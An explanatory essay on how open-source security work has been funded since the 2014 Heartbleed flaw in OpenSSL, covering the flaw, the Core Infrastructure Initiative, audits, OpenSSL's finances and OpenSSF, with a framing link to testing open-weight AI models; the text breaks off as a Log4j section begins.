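# Funding open-source security after Heartbleed, and what it teaches about paying to test open AI models

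## Background: open code, open model weights and the Heartbleed flaw of 2014

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts traffic between computers. Web servers, phones, firewalls and banks all use it, often without their owners knowing. In April 2014 the OpenSSL project disclosed a flaw, called Heartbleed, that let strangers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Reporters found that a handful of people, most of them volunteers, maintained the library, and that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations.

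Heartbleed raised the question of who pays to check something that is widely used and free. Companies, foundations and the German government have since tried several ways of funding such checks on free software, beginning with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a pooled corporate fund that the Linux Foundation started that same month. The same question now arises for AI models that anyone can download, and more than a decade of experience with software can help answer it where the two cases are alike.

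### Terms

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and share. A maintainer reviews, repairs and releases an open-source project's code, sometimes for a salary and often in the evening after another job. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. Once public, it usually receives a number in a shared catalogue, the CVE list (Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160). A patch is a code change that removes the flaw and goes out to users as an update. Before anyone writes a patch, somebody has to triage the incoming flaw reports, sorting real from false and urgent from minor.

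An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Developers often don't release the training data or training code, which makes these models less open than open-source software. A derivative model is a changed copy of an open-weight model, such as one that someone has trained further on new data.

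In an audit, outside specialists examine a code base according to a plan and write a report. Nobody can read a model's weights line by line the way a reviewer reads code, so the nearest equivalent for a model is an evaluation, a set of tests that measures what the model can do or how it behaves. Both can be one-off events. Routine scrutiny means repeating tests on a schedule for every widely used release, whether or not the results are new or publishable. It is the hardest kind of scrutiny to fund, because researchers get a paper and a reputation for finding a spectacular flaw but very little for confirming that this month's release is as sound as last month's.

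### Free riding

Suppose 50 firms use the same free library, and a thorough check of it would cost 100. The check would spare each firm 10 in expected losses, so together they would save 500, five times the cost. But a firm that paid for the check alone would spend 100 to save 10, a net loss of 90.

Splitting the bill evenly would cost each firm 2 and leave it 8 ahead. But a firm that stays out while the other 49 pay still saves its 10 and contributes nothing, and every firm has the same incentive. Even eleven firms could split the bill at about 9.1 apiece and come out slightly ahead, though the 39 that stayed out would do far better. Using something that others pay to maintain without contributing to its cost is called free riding. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, applied the term to open source in MIT Technology Review's *Where’s the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?*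 (2014). Wysopal complained that companies that got huge value from the software "are not giving a lot of money to keep it going".

The arithmetic leaves out differences in firm size. A firm with more than 100 at stake would sensibly pay for the whole check itself, which may partly explain why a Google employee was the first to find Heartbleed. The arithmetic also assumes that willing firms have somewhere to send the money. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC How Heartbleed Provoked the Reinvention of OpenSSL*, OpenSSL had little organisational structure through which companies could have supported it, and because nothing terrible had happened yet, few people thought it posed any danger. So some of what looks like free riding before 2014 was probably ignorance of the risk, and some was the lack of an easy way to fund the project.

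### How the flaw worked

Setting up an encrypted connection takes several steps, so two computers may keep an idle connection open rather than set up a new one later. *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), a technical standard for the internet, defined a "heartbeat" for this purpose. One side sends a short message and the other sends the same content back, which confirms that the connection still works.

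A heartbeat message has four parts:

- one byte for the type of message (request or response)
- two bytes that state the length of the content
- the content itself, known as the payload
- at least 16 bytes of random padding, which the receiver ignores

When a client uses the protocol correctly to send the word "hello", it writes 5 in the length field because the payload is 5 bytes long. The whole message is 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes. The server reads the 5, copies 5 bytes starting at the "h", and sends them back.

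An attacker could send the same 24 bytes but write 16,000 in the length field. The flawed version of OpenSSL did not compare that number with the size of the message it had received, so it would copy 16,000 bytes starting at the "h" and send them back to the attacker: the five letters of "hello", the 16 bytes of padding, and the next 15,979 bytes in the server's memory, whatever they contained. The length field is two bytes long and can hold any number up to 65,535, which is why news reports mentioned 64 kilobytes per request.

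Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller prepared the repair, and Stephen Henson, OpenSSL's most active developer, entered it into the code. The central lines, from Henson, in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, are these:

```
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;
```

Here `payload` is the length the sender states, and the expression to the right of the "greater than" sign is the actual length of the message received. The honest client's message gives 24 on both sides, so the server answers, but the attacker's gives 16,019 on the left and 24 on the right, so the server drops it without replying. A second new line drops any message too short to hold even the type, the length field and the padding.

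Robin Seggelmann and colleagues had already included the check in the standard, which requires a receiver to silently discard a message whose stated length is too large. They also wrote that the heartbeat raised no new security considerations. Seggelmann then wrote the OpenSSL version and left the check out, which he called "a really simple mistake" in a statement in The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014). The OpenSSL developer who reviewed the code didn't notice the omission.

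An attacker couldn't choose which piece of memory came back, and many replies held nothing useful, but the attacker could keep sending requests. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic for other sites, set up a vulnerable server and challenged the public to extract its private key, the secret that proves a site's identity. Communications of the ACM reported that one researcher succeeded with 2.5 million requests and another with about 100,000.

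### How far it reached

The heartbeat code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users with version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it independently on 2 April. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw and released a repaired version on 7 April, after the code had been public for a little over two years.

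These dates come from *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014), which also gives the most careful estimate of the flaw's reach, between 24 and 55% of the secure sites among the million most popular. The range is wide because hardly anyone had paid attention to the heartbeat feature before April 2014, and many large sites had patched the flaw before the researchers could begin scanning.

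They based the upper figure on their own scan, made two days after disclosure. About 60% of secure sites supported the heartbeat, and 91% of those ran web server software that used OpenSSL in a vulnerable way. Multiplying the two gives 55%, which assumes that all of those sites were originally vulnerable. They based the lower figure on a survey from before the disclosure, in which 32.6% of secure sites supported two newer versions of the encryption protocol. OpenSSL had added these versions in the same release as the heartbeat. Of the sites that supported them, 72.7% ran the vulnerable server software, which gives 23.7%.

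Other figures from the time fall outside this range. The web survey firm Netcraft found the heartbeat switched on at 17.5% of the secure sites it surveyed, about half a million certificates. Codenomicon suggested 66%, which was the combined market share of two web server programs. Durumeric and colleagues thought that figure was probably too high, and confirmed that at least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable, including Google, Yahoo and Netflix.

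The known damage was smaller than the exposure. Traffic recordings from four networks showed no attacks before the disclosure, though they would have missed a few targeted attacks elsewhere. Attempts to exploit the flaw began within a day of the announcement and eventually came from almost 700 sources. David Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014, since updated) cites a breach at the American hospital company Community Health Systems that started with Heartbleed and exposed the data of an estimated 4.5 million patients. Almost two months after the disclosure, 3% of the secure sites in the top million still hadn't installed the patch.

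### OpenSSL's money and people

Steve Marquess was president of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for OpenSSL. In April 2014 he described its finances in an essay, *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, which Zeus News reproduced in full. Donations had come to about $2,000 a year, and gross revenue had not passed $1 million in any of the foundation's five years. In the week after Heartbleed was disclosed, about 200 people donated. Most gave $5 or $10, and the total was about $9,000.

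The foundation charged $250 an hour for consulting. At that rate, a normal year's donations would have bought eight hours of work, and the emergency gifts another 36. Marquess told LinuxInsider that the yearly donations went each December to the project member "who did the most thankless work that year".

Nearly all the rest came from contracts. Support agreements started at $20,000 a year, according to Millman in *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, and other customers hired the developers to add a feature or adapt the library to a product. With very few exceptions, these customers paid for a specific result, not for managing releases, reviewing code or cleaning up old code. Agencies of the US Defense Department had given substantial sums over a decade, but the money was for government certification of a special version, and in Marquess's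 opinion that work did nothing for the overall quality of the library. So very little of the "under $1 million" was available for maintenance.

Free riding would produce roughly this pattern. A firm that pays for a feature gets that feature, but if it pays for a code review, it shares the benefit with every competitor that runs the same library.

Marquess asked companies and governments for "at least a half dozen full time OpenSSL team members, not just one". Sources disagree about whether OpenSSL had even one. Marquess's essay counts Henson, who had no other job, as one. KCCI's *Your Internet security relies on a few volunteers* (2014), a local station's copy of a CNN report, agrees and adds Marquess's guess that everyone's work added up to perhaps two full-time jobs. But Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, states that OpenSSL had no full-time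 developers. The security news site Threatpost also describes Henson and Andy Polyakov, hired after Heartbleed with money from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, as the project's "first full-timers".

The most likely explanation is that the two sides count different things. Henson worked on OpenSSL all day, but he lived on contract income, so he spent part of the day on work for clients. Nobody drew a salary for maintaining the library. By either count, the staff was tiny for a program of 429,699 lines. Walden found that by April 2014 the project had almost 1,500 open issues that nobody had dealt with, no plan for releases and no policy for handling vulnerabilities.

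### Would more money have prevented it?

Many people believe that Heartbleed was a mistake made by an underfunded project, and that a better-funded one would have avoided it. Marquess came close to endorsing this view when he wrote that the real mystery was why such a thing hadn't happened more often. The view has much to support it, but it needs a few qualifications.

Wheeler points out that OpenSSL was turning money away. When Heartbleed was disclosed, the foundation held about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to carry out. At $250 an hour, that is 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Clients phoned to beg for Henson's time, and some asked whether offering to pay more would help.

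I don't think this refutes the underfunding story, because the money on offer came with work attached.

Client projects took Henson's time away from the library, so refusing contracts was one way to protect maintenance. The backlog does show that money alone wouldn't have produced reviewers overnight, because few people had the skill and most of them already had good jobs. A steady salary could still buy more hours from those who knew the code, and over time it could bring in others. OpenSSL (2023) counted six people whom it paid to work on the project full-time, as many as Marquess had wanted.

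People had run many automated tools on OpenSSL, but those tools missed the Heartbleed flaw. Wheeler explains why each of the common methods missed it.

Static analysis tools search source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Heartbleed was a read past the end of a block of memory, a well-known type of error that these tools look for. But OpenSSL's code was too tangled for them to trace where the length value had come from. Three leading commercial products, Coverity, Klocwork and CodeSonar, would all have missed the flaw in their normal configuration. *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis* (Miller, Kupsch and colleagues, 2016) later reported that such tools missed it when run on the flawed code. Wheeler found one exception, a free research tool named CQual++, which its user described as rather difficult to run and interpret.

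Ordinary test suites mostly confirm that correct input gives correct output, and a heartbeat request that stated its length correctly worked as intended. Tools that measure how much of the code a test suite exercises didn't help either, because they only cover existing lines and the flaw was a missing length check. Fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of semi-random input, usually detect a flaw only when the program crashes. Writing past the end of a block of memory often causes a crash, but Heartbleed involved reading past the end, which usually doesn't, so the server would have leaked its memory to the fuzzer and kept running.

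Spending more on off-the-shelf scanners would therefore have given a project very little protection. But other methods would have worked, and Wheeler ranks them roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The table lists some of them.

| Method | How it would have exposed Heartbleed | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tests | A test sends a false length and fails if the server replies | Somebody to write a test for each kind of bad input |
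| Fuzzing with a memory checker | The checker halts the program at the first read out of bounds | Free tools, computing time, some skill |
| Review with a checklist | The reviewer must show that the code validates every field | Discipline on every change |
| Fuzzing that examines replies | A huge reply to a tiny request raises an alarm | A description of what replies should look like |
| A safer programming language | The language itself blocks the read | Rewriting the library |
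| Independent audit | A specialist reads the code on the assumption that it is unsafe | Scarce experts and a way to pay them |

Two of these methods did find the flaw in 2014. Mehta was reviewing source code, and Codenomicon had just extended its fuzzer to examine replies. The evidence for fuzzing with a memory checker came a year later, when Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, rediscovered the flaw in six hours of running time with two free tools and no prior knowledge of its details. Böck acknowledged that the fuzzer had improved a lot since early 2014 and probably couldn't have found the flaw so easily then.

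Negative tests, by contrast, needed no new technology. Someone only had to read the standard and write down every way a message could break its rules. Wheeler suggests that one shared set of these tests could serve every program that implements the same protocol. Such a set would also be a clear example of the check that costs 100 and saves everyone 10.

Audits cost more than automated tools but find more flaws. In an earlier experiment by Kupsch and Miller, which Wheeler cites, human reviewers found 15 serious vulnerabilities in a sample program, while two commercial tools found six and one, all of which the humans had also found. The experiment covered only one program, but the gap was large. Marquess told LinuxInsider that formal audits "would require funding we don't have". Researchers had just raised nearly $60,000 from the public to audit TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, which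 was about as much as OpenSSL would receive in thirty years of donations.

The timing of an audit also matters, because an audit examines one version of the code. Even an excellent audit of OpenSSL that ended in the autumn of 2011 would have missed the Heartbleed flaw, which entered the code on New Year's Eve. To catch it before release, someone would have had to carefully check that change, or version 1.0.1 as a whole, in the first ten weeks of 2012. No customer was paying for this kind of routine review.

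Underfunding may also have contributed to the tools' failure. Wheeler blames that failure mainly on the complexity of the code, and simplifying old code is the sort of work that no contract covered. The idea that simpler code is more secure seems plausible, but Wheeler admits to having seen no rigorous data for it, which weakens the argument.

Defenders of open source had a saying, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The Register estimated that perhaps two people had studied the heartbeat code before its release. Marquess told Communications of the ACM that the saying was valid but that the key word was "enough", since visible code doesn't help if no one has the time or motivation to look at it.

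Having money didn't guarantee that anyone looked for flaws, either. In 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in its own encryption code, which had accepted certain invalid certificates because nobody had tested whether it would reject them. The same year, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in its equivalent of OpenSSL that let attackers run their own programs on a victim's machine, which is worse than a memory leak. According to Wheeler, that code was at least 15 years old, and Microsoft had spent years looking for flaws of this kind. Large companies that used OpenSSL, most of them far richer than the project, also had two years to find Heartbleed.

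A funder could have paid someone in early 2012 to test the heartbeat feature with false lengths, and that test would almost certainly have caught the flaw. But even with the money available, whoever held the budget might have chosen to pay for a new feature or another scanner instead.

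## 2014 to 2019: the Core Infrastructure Initiative and the repair of OpenSSL

Companies that relied on open-source software paid into the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit consortium that hosts shared software projects, passed the money on, so firms that wanted to help no longer had to work out how to pay a group of volunteers with hardly any organisation behind them.

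### How the fund chose projects

The funding companies sat on a steering committee that set the priorities, and a seven-member advisory board told the committee which projects most needed help. The board members announced by the Linux Foundation (2014) included the Linux developers Alan Cox and Ted Ts'o, the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security writer Bruce Schneier. The roles overlapped a little, which was probably hard to avoid in such a small field. Ts'o worked for Google, one of the funders, and Green had co-founded the Open Crypto Audit Project, which received the money to audit OpenSSL.

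Nineteen companies, including Amazon, Cisco, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, initially promised almost $4 million, according to OpenForum Europe. *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues to Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (Kerner, 2015) reported that by February 2015 the commitments had reached about $5.5 million over three years, and the CII had allocated roughly half of it.

This was little money for companies of that size. Split evenly among nineteen firms, $5.5 million over three years is about $96,000 per firm per year. It was also little for the task. At the $250 an hour OpenSSL had charged for consulting, the whole fund would have paid for about 7,300 hours a year, or fewer than four people working full-time on all of the internet's neglected software.

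The first grants went to OpenSSL, OpenSSH (a program for logging in to remote computers) and the Network Time Protocol project, whose software synchronizes computers' clocks. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, told Kerner that the CII was looking for "market failures", projects whose funding had not kept up with their importance. Linux didn't qualify, because plenty of companies already paid people to work on it.

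GnuPG, a program that encrypts email and confirms that software downloads are genuine, did qualify. Werner Koch developed it largely alone. The CII, which had identified the need months before the press did, committed $60,000 to Koch in January 2015. In early February the news site ProPublica described his money troubles, and individual readers then gave €120,000, more than the CII's grant.

The CII ran a census to find such projects systematically. It collected data on how widely people used each package, how many bugs it had, how quickly its developers responded and how active its community was. The census produced a table of more than 170 projects that might be at risk, according to Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*, which looked at the fund three years after its start. Nicko van Someren, who spoke for the CII in that article, hoped to make the census continuous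 in 2017.

Applicants had to set out milestones and explain how the money would improve security. The CII could renew a grant if the team was making progress and the project was still a priority. Van Someren said the fund paid for some maintenance but preferred work that would be of lasting use to the community over "preserving the status quo".

That rule is sensible for a small fund, but it fits routine scrutiny poorly, because checking each new release mostly preserves the status quo and never reaches a final milestone.

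### Developers and rules for OpenSSL

The CII paid Stephen Henson and Andy Polyakov to work on OpenSSL full-time for three years, and donations paid for two more full-time developers. According to Walden, the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members by December 2014, four of them full-time. The CII also paid for the team to meet in person for the first time in the project's fifteen years.

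The meeting cost very little compared with the salaries but may have mattered nearly as much. Members used it to draft a release strategy with end dates for old versions, a security policy and a coding style guide, all of which the project had lacked. Since July 2014 the project had also required a core team member to approve every change, and it later required two approvals. Adding a second reader was a direct response to Heartbleed, an error that a lone reviewer had missed.

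### The audit

The Open Crypto Audit Project organised the audit, and the security firm NCC Group carried it out. OpenSSL was rewriting large parts of its code for version 1.1.0, and the auditors waited until the new code had settled. They then examined the development version during 2015, so OpenSSL could fix flaws before users received the new code.

The Linux Foundation had described the plan as an audit of the entire code base, but NCC Group (2015) warned that the audit would not cover every part of it. *The OpenSSL 1.1 Audit* (White, 2016), a set of slides by one of the organisers, gives the code's length as between 412,000 and 494,000 lines, depending on the counting method. A slide on the audit's limits presents schedule, funding and quality as three options from which only two can be chosen.

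The auditors started with the code that reads certificates, the files that prove a site's identity. They took about 20 million real certificates and reduced them to 277 that sent the program down different paths. They used those 277 as starting material for a fuzzer, which ran each of two certificate-reading functions in OpenSSL more than 28 million times over 228 hours without a crash.

Later in the year they turned to the code that sets up and manages encrypted connections, which is where Heartbleed had been. They found two errors that might have let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and two that might have let an attacker take a service offline. One of the errors that threatened service was in DTLS, a variant of the encryption protocol that the organisers had given a lower priority.

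None of the audit's findings amounted to a flaw of even moderate severity in a version that users already had, according to OpenSSL (2016). So the alarming ones were either confined to unreleased code or less dangerous than they first looked. The auditors also made five broad recommendations, and several of them bear on Heartbleed:

- OpenSSL should stop assembling messages by copying bytes by hand. The project wrote a set of safe functions and converted all of its connection code to them.
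- It should make fuzzing part of development. It did, and Google's free OSS-Fuzz service began to run some of the tests continuously.
- It should fill fresh memory with zeros, so that a read past the end of a message would leak nothing useful. OpenSSL replied by pointing to new functions that prevent such reads in the first place.

The remaining two concerned long, tangled functions and ignored compiler warnings. OpenSSL had made good progress on both by December 2016.

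A successful audit of unreleased code leaves very little public trace, because flaws that never reach users get no CVE numbers. Walden found only one entry in OpenSSL's vulnerability list that credits these auditors. The CVE count is therefore a poor measure of the audit's value.

Two more audits followed. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges such work, published an audit of version 1.1.1 in 2019. Its auditors had found two flaws early enough for OpenSSL to fix them before release. In 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenSSL's general cryptographic code, with money from the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega programme. It reported 24 findings, none of which needed a CVE number, according to OpenSSL (2024). Three audits in about nine years is far more than OpenSSL had before Heartbleed, but audits were still occasional, and the routine checking came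 from the reviewers and the fuzzers.

### The badge

The CII started a best-practices badge in 2015. A project earns it by certifying that it meets 66 criteria in areas such as handling bug reports, testing and controlling changes. Earning the badge takes time but is free, so the CII could offer it to thousands of projects that it could not have funded.

The programme's organisers also scored OpenSSL as it had been in February 2014, and it met 62% of the criteria. OpenSSF's *OpenSSL before Heartbleed* lists the gaps. The website didn't explain clearly how to contribute or how to report a vulnerability, and the project had no general plan to run analysis tools before a release. It also hadn't acquired an encryption certificate for its website. OpenSSL fixed these problems and got its badge in February 2016.

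The badge alone probably would not have prevented Heartbleed. Fuzzing with a memory checker, Böck's method, is on the list only as a suggestion, so a project could skip it and still pass. Because projects certify themselves, the badge depends on their honesty, although anyone can read and dispute their answers. By 2017 more than 600 projects had signed up and more than 60 had met the standard.

### Measuring the repair

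Walden's study of OpenSSL, which covers its history to the end of 2019, is the most careful attempt to measure what changed. It uses a method called regression discontinuity. The researcher picks a cutoff date, fits one straight line to the months before it and another to the months after, and measures the jump between the lines at the cutoff. The underlying assumption is that the old trend would have continued if nothing had happened. In symbols:

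```
y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε
```

Here *y* is the quantity measured in month *t*, such as the number of statements in the code, and *c* is the cutoff. *D* is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. *α* is the level just before the cutoff, *τ* is the jump at the cutoff, *β₁* is the old slope, *β₂* is the change in slope, and *ε* is the variation not explained by the lines.

For the code itself, Walden set the cutoff at February 2015, when the large changes began, and used 25 months on each side. The team had spent the ten months since Heartbleed recruiting people and writing policies. For commits (recorded changes to the code) and their authors, Walden set the cutoff at April 2014 because activity picked up immediately after Heartbleed. Those figures vary a lot from month to month, so Walden used 50 months on each side.

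| Measure | Just before the cutoff | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of code | 113,341 | 101,081 |
| Source files | 941 | 849 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity (independent paths through the code) | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Deepest nesting of one block of code inside another | 13 | 7 |
| Style inconsistency score | 57.0 | 4.1 |
| Commits per month | 46 | 169 |
| Authors per month | 7 | 21 |

The rows with the largest changes deserve the least weight. In February 2015 the team reformatted the whole code base, which explains the fall in style inconsistency. The deepest nesting halved the same month, so some of that improvement may come from changes in layout rather than logic. The 11% cut in statements and the 7% fall in complexity are smaller but more convincing, since developers had deleted support for obsolete computers and for SSLv2, an old protocol that exposed users to attack.

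The rise in activity lasted. Matt Caswell, a member of OpenSSL's management committee, gave similar figures in SecurityWeek's *Evolution of OpenSSL Security After Heartbleed*: 30 people made 469 commits to the main code in 2013, and about 150 people made more than 1,800 in 2019. But of the 554 people who contributed after Heartbleed in Walden's data, 331 did so only once.

Testing improved as well. Version 1.0.1 had 42 unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) and version 1.1.1 had 152. By 2019 the tests exercised 64% of the code, up from 55% in 2016.

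### Why the number of known flaws went up

People reported 66 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed, and 110 in the roughly five years after it. The yearly rate of reports rose almost fivefold just as companies began paying to make the library safer, but it would be naive to conclude that the library had become more dangerous.

Suppose instead that a program contains 100 flaws. If searchers find 4% of them in a year, they will report four and leave 96 in place. If they find 30%, they will report 30 and leave 70. The program is safer to use in the second case, even though more flaws have been reported.

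Reports of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL averaged 4 a year before 2014 and 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, when people found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were older and had gone unnoticed.

Walden also found direct evidence that nobody had been looking for vulnerabilities. Developers' notes mention fixes prompted by the Coverity scanner from 2006 until January 2009, then not again until 5 May 2014, four weeks after Heartbleed became public. The figure of 4 vulnerabilities a year is also partly an artefact of when records began. OpenSSL did not record vulnerabilities until 2002, so the first few of the sixteen years could not add any to the total.

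After 2016 the count fell to about 7 a year, and the average severity dropped from 5.3 to 4.2 on a ten-point scale. Caswell believes that the library had become more secure. The low count alone can't prove this, since the low count before 2014 may have meant that nobody was looking. But Caswell's reading is plausible because the project kept looking for flaws after 2016. It continued to run Coverity and fuzzers, and it commissioned another audit. The drop in severity adds some support, since a less thorough search wouldn't obviously find only the mild flaws.

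The five flaws in new code are weaker evidence than they seem. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and by the end of 2016 people had had less time than that to find flaws in code written in 2015 or 2016.

Walden concludes that vulnerability counts are a poor measure of security, and that activity and good practices may be better ones. But the study covers a single project, and it doesn't show that projects with more commits or a badge suffer fewer break-ins.

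### How much credit the fund deserves

The study also cannot separate the effect of the CII's money from everything else that happened to OpenSSL after April 2014, because it had no similar library for comparison that went through the same scare without the grants. Over the same period, donors paid for two developers and companies lent staff. Rich Salz of Akamai, the only team member who agreed to an interview with Walden, joined a couple of months after Heartbleed and helped modernise how the project worked. Researchers searched for the next famous flaw, and a bug bounty programme paid them over $31,000 in total for what they found in OpenSSL.

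Two groups decided that OpenSSL was beyond repair, or at least not worth waiting for, and each started a rival fork, a separate copy of the code developed independently by a new team. Google's fork, BoringSSL, served Android and the Chrome browser. LibreSSL came from OpenBSD, an operating system project known for its attention to security. Both teams began by removing old algorithms and support for old machines, months before OpenSSL's own clean-up. The competition may have pushed OpenSSL to improve, but a regression on OpenSSL alone could not detect that effect.

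Google's BoringSSL is what one would expect from a company with enough at stake to pay for all the checking of its code itself. Google could decide what went into the code without asking anyone. LibreSSL still relies on donations, which the OpenBSD Foundation was raising for it and its sister projects in 2026. Neither replaced OpenSSL, which was still the most common encryption library on public web servers five years after Heartbleed.

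The CII's money almost certainly made the repair faster. It let two people who knew the code stop living on client work, and it is hard to see who else would have paid them in 2014. The evidence supports crediting the repair to a combination of money, publicity, volunteers and new rules, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The Network Time Protocol

The same fund had a much worse result with the Network Time Protocol project. Computers all over the world depended on the project's software, which was largely maintained by a couple of people. Some developers had left in a hostile split to build a rival version, NTPsec, and the CII funded both projects.

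Linux Magazine judged that this did little about the chronic shortage of money and staff, and left two rival projects where there had been one. The CII renewed neither grant for 2017, perhaps because of the quarrel.

OpenSSL also had rivals, but Google and OpenBSD supported their own forks, and the CII backed only the original. With the time software, the CII tried to keep two weak teams going on a small budget, in a field that had barely supported one. Paying both may have looked fair, or like a hedge. A fund that knew it could afford only one team would have had to choose one or make a merger a condition of the grant. The CII did sometimes set conditions, such as requiring a project to keep its code in a modern version-control system.

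### The end of the CII

The companies had made their three-year pledges shortly after Heartbleed alarmed them. Nothing obliged them to renew, and as the memory of the bug faded, each had the same incentive as before to let others pay. The CII's pool could support only a handful of teams. Van Someren said in 2017 that the CII had more work than money, and that dozens or even hundreds of widely used projects would struggle to respond to a serious flaw.

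Caswell told SecurityWeek that nearly all of the funding OpenSSL received after Heartbleed had ended by about 2020. Only two people were then working on the code full-time, not counting those lent by their employers. In August 2020 the Linux Foundation launched the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which merged the CII's work with that of other industry groups and took over the badge.

### Support contracts

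In a 2023 post about its finances, OpenSSL thanked the CII for helping at a critical time and described the grants as a short-term measure. The project had then tried selling individual features, which brought in cash but no steady income. It also had eight corporate sponsors in 2023, ranging from one at the platinum level to three at bronze. Their gifts covered computers and infrastructure but were too small and variable to pay for staff.

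OpenSSL successfully raised money by selling support contracts to companies. These had been its main source of income since 2020, and by 2023 it had just over 70 of them. They paid for eight full-time consultants. That number includes management and administration, which may be why it is higher than the six full-time workers OpenSSL counted elsewhere that year.

The contracts succeeded where appeals had failed because they offered two things that companies need and can't get without paying. The library itself is free to everyone.

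One service that OpenSSL sells is repairs to old versions. It stopped issuing free fixes for version 1.0.2 at the end of 2019, but many firms had built that version into products they couldn't quickly change. They could pay OpenSSL for another year or two of patches while they moved to version 3, which contributed to the sharp rise in demand for contracts in 2020. OpenSSL could sell these extra patches because its release strategy of December 2014, which the CII's money had helped to produce, gave each version an end date. More companies called as version 1.1.1 approached its own end date in 2023.

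The other is a certificate under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic software. Federal agencies generally have to buy products that meet this standard. A laboratory tests one version of the code, and the government then certifies that version. White put the cost of a new certificate for OpenSSL at $350,000 or more. A company that sells to the government can pay that itself, or pay OpenSSL much less to reissue OpenSSL's certificate under the company's name.

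Marquess complained in 2014 that certification money did nothing to improve the library's quality. That money now helps more, because OpenSSL's consultants divide their time between customers and general development. A customer who wants a certificate therefore also pays for some of the maintenance that benefits everyone else.

The arrangement leaves users who can't pay without security fixes for old versions, and the project earns more when its customers are slow to upgrade. Few other projects could copy it, since most free libraries have no certificate that a government requires.

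### OpenSSL in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 OpenSSL reorganised into two bodies of equal standing. The OpenSSL Corporation serves commercial users and the OpenSSL Foundation serves everyone else (Arapov and Hudson, 2025).

Their finances allow a comparison between contracts and gifts. The Corporation took all of its 2025 revenue from support contracts and came close to breaking even, according to the OpenSSL Corporation (2026). It nearly doubled its capacity, to 21 staff, and 86% of customers renewed. The Foundation was also hiring, but it drew on old cash reserves to do so, and the OpenSSL Foundation (2024) planned to rely almost entirely on fundraising. Its first annual report thanked seven sponsors, the largest of which was Bloomberg.

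The OpenSSL Corporation charges about as much for its highest tier of support as one engineer costs for a year. Some work is too expensive for even a customer of that size to fund alone, so groups of five or six vendors have shared the cost. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) says the original FIPS-certified code was funded this way. Vendors in these groups still have a reason to free-ride, but each group is small enough for its members to notice who hasn't paid.

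Paid staff made 50% of the commits in 2025 and 62% in the first months of 2026, when they also did 78% of the reviews. Other companies' share of commits fell from 29% to 13%.

Searching for flaws has meanwhile become much easier. In April 2026 maintainers of open-source cryptographic software reported that incoming vulnerability reports had risen by 1,500% as people pointed AI tools at the code. Some reports were excellent, but most were noise, and as many as twenty people might send the same finding. The Corporation decided to hire someone just to coordinate the response.

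In September OpenSSL patched about a dozen vulnerabilities at once, some of high severity (Kovacs, 2026, *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*). A few days later Caswell, by then an executive director at OpenSSL, argued that open source needed more people to fix the vulnerabilities AI was finding (Caswell, 2026, *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*). OpenSSL had about twenty paid staff, which very few other open-source projects have.

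## 2020 to 2026: the Open Source Security Foundation, Alpha-Omega and the shortage of repair

In 2020, OpenSSF took over the work of the CII, which had been a fund with a short list of recipients. OpenSSF is a membership body that companies pay annual dues to join. Each top-tier member appoints someone to the governing board, which controls the budget. A Technical Advisory Council oversees the technical work and awards small grants for it.

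Annual dues should be steadier than the CII's three-year pledges, but they don't stop free riding. OpenSSF (2026) counted 117 members in 2025, a tiny share of the organisations that rely on open-source software, and nearly everything the members pay for is free to everyone else.

OpenSSF puts much of its effort into resources that any project can use without applying for a grant. Besides the badge it inherited from the CII, it offers Scorecard, a program that inspects a project's public repository and rates practices such as whether a second person reviews each change. Outsiders can use these ratings to partly check what projects claim when they apply for the badge. Another tool, Sigstore, lets developers sign a release so users can confirm where it came from. OpenSSF's free courses had nearly 20,000 enrolments in 2025.

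The council's grants totaled just over $660,000 that year across 14 initiatives, an average of about $47,000. The average grant would pay for less than five weeks of one person's time at OpenSSL's old consulting rate.

Free tools help maintainers who have spare time. But a maintainer who learns from a low score that nobody reviews the code still has to find a reviewer.

### Log4j and the $150 million plan

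In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs of what they do. If the text being logged contained a certain kind of command, Log4j carried it out. An attacker could type one into any field that a server might log, such as a username, and make the server download and run the attacker's own program.

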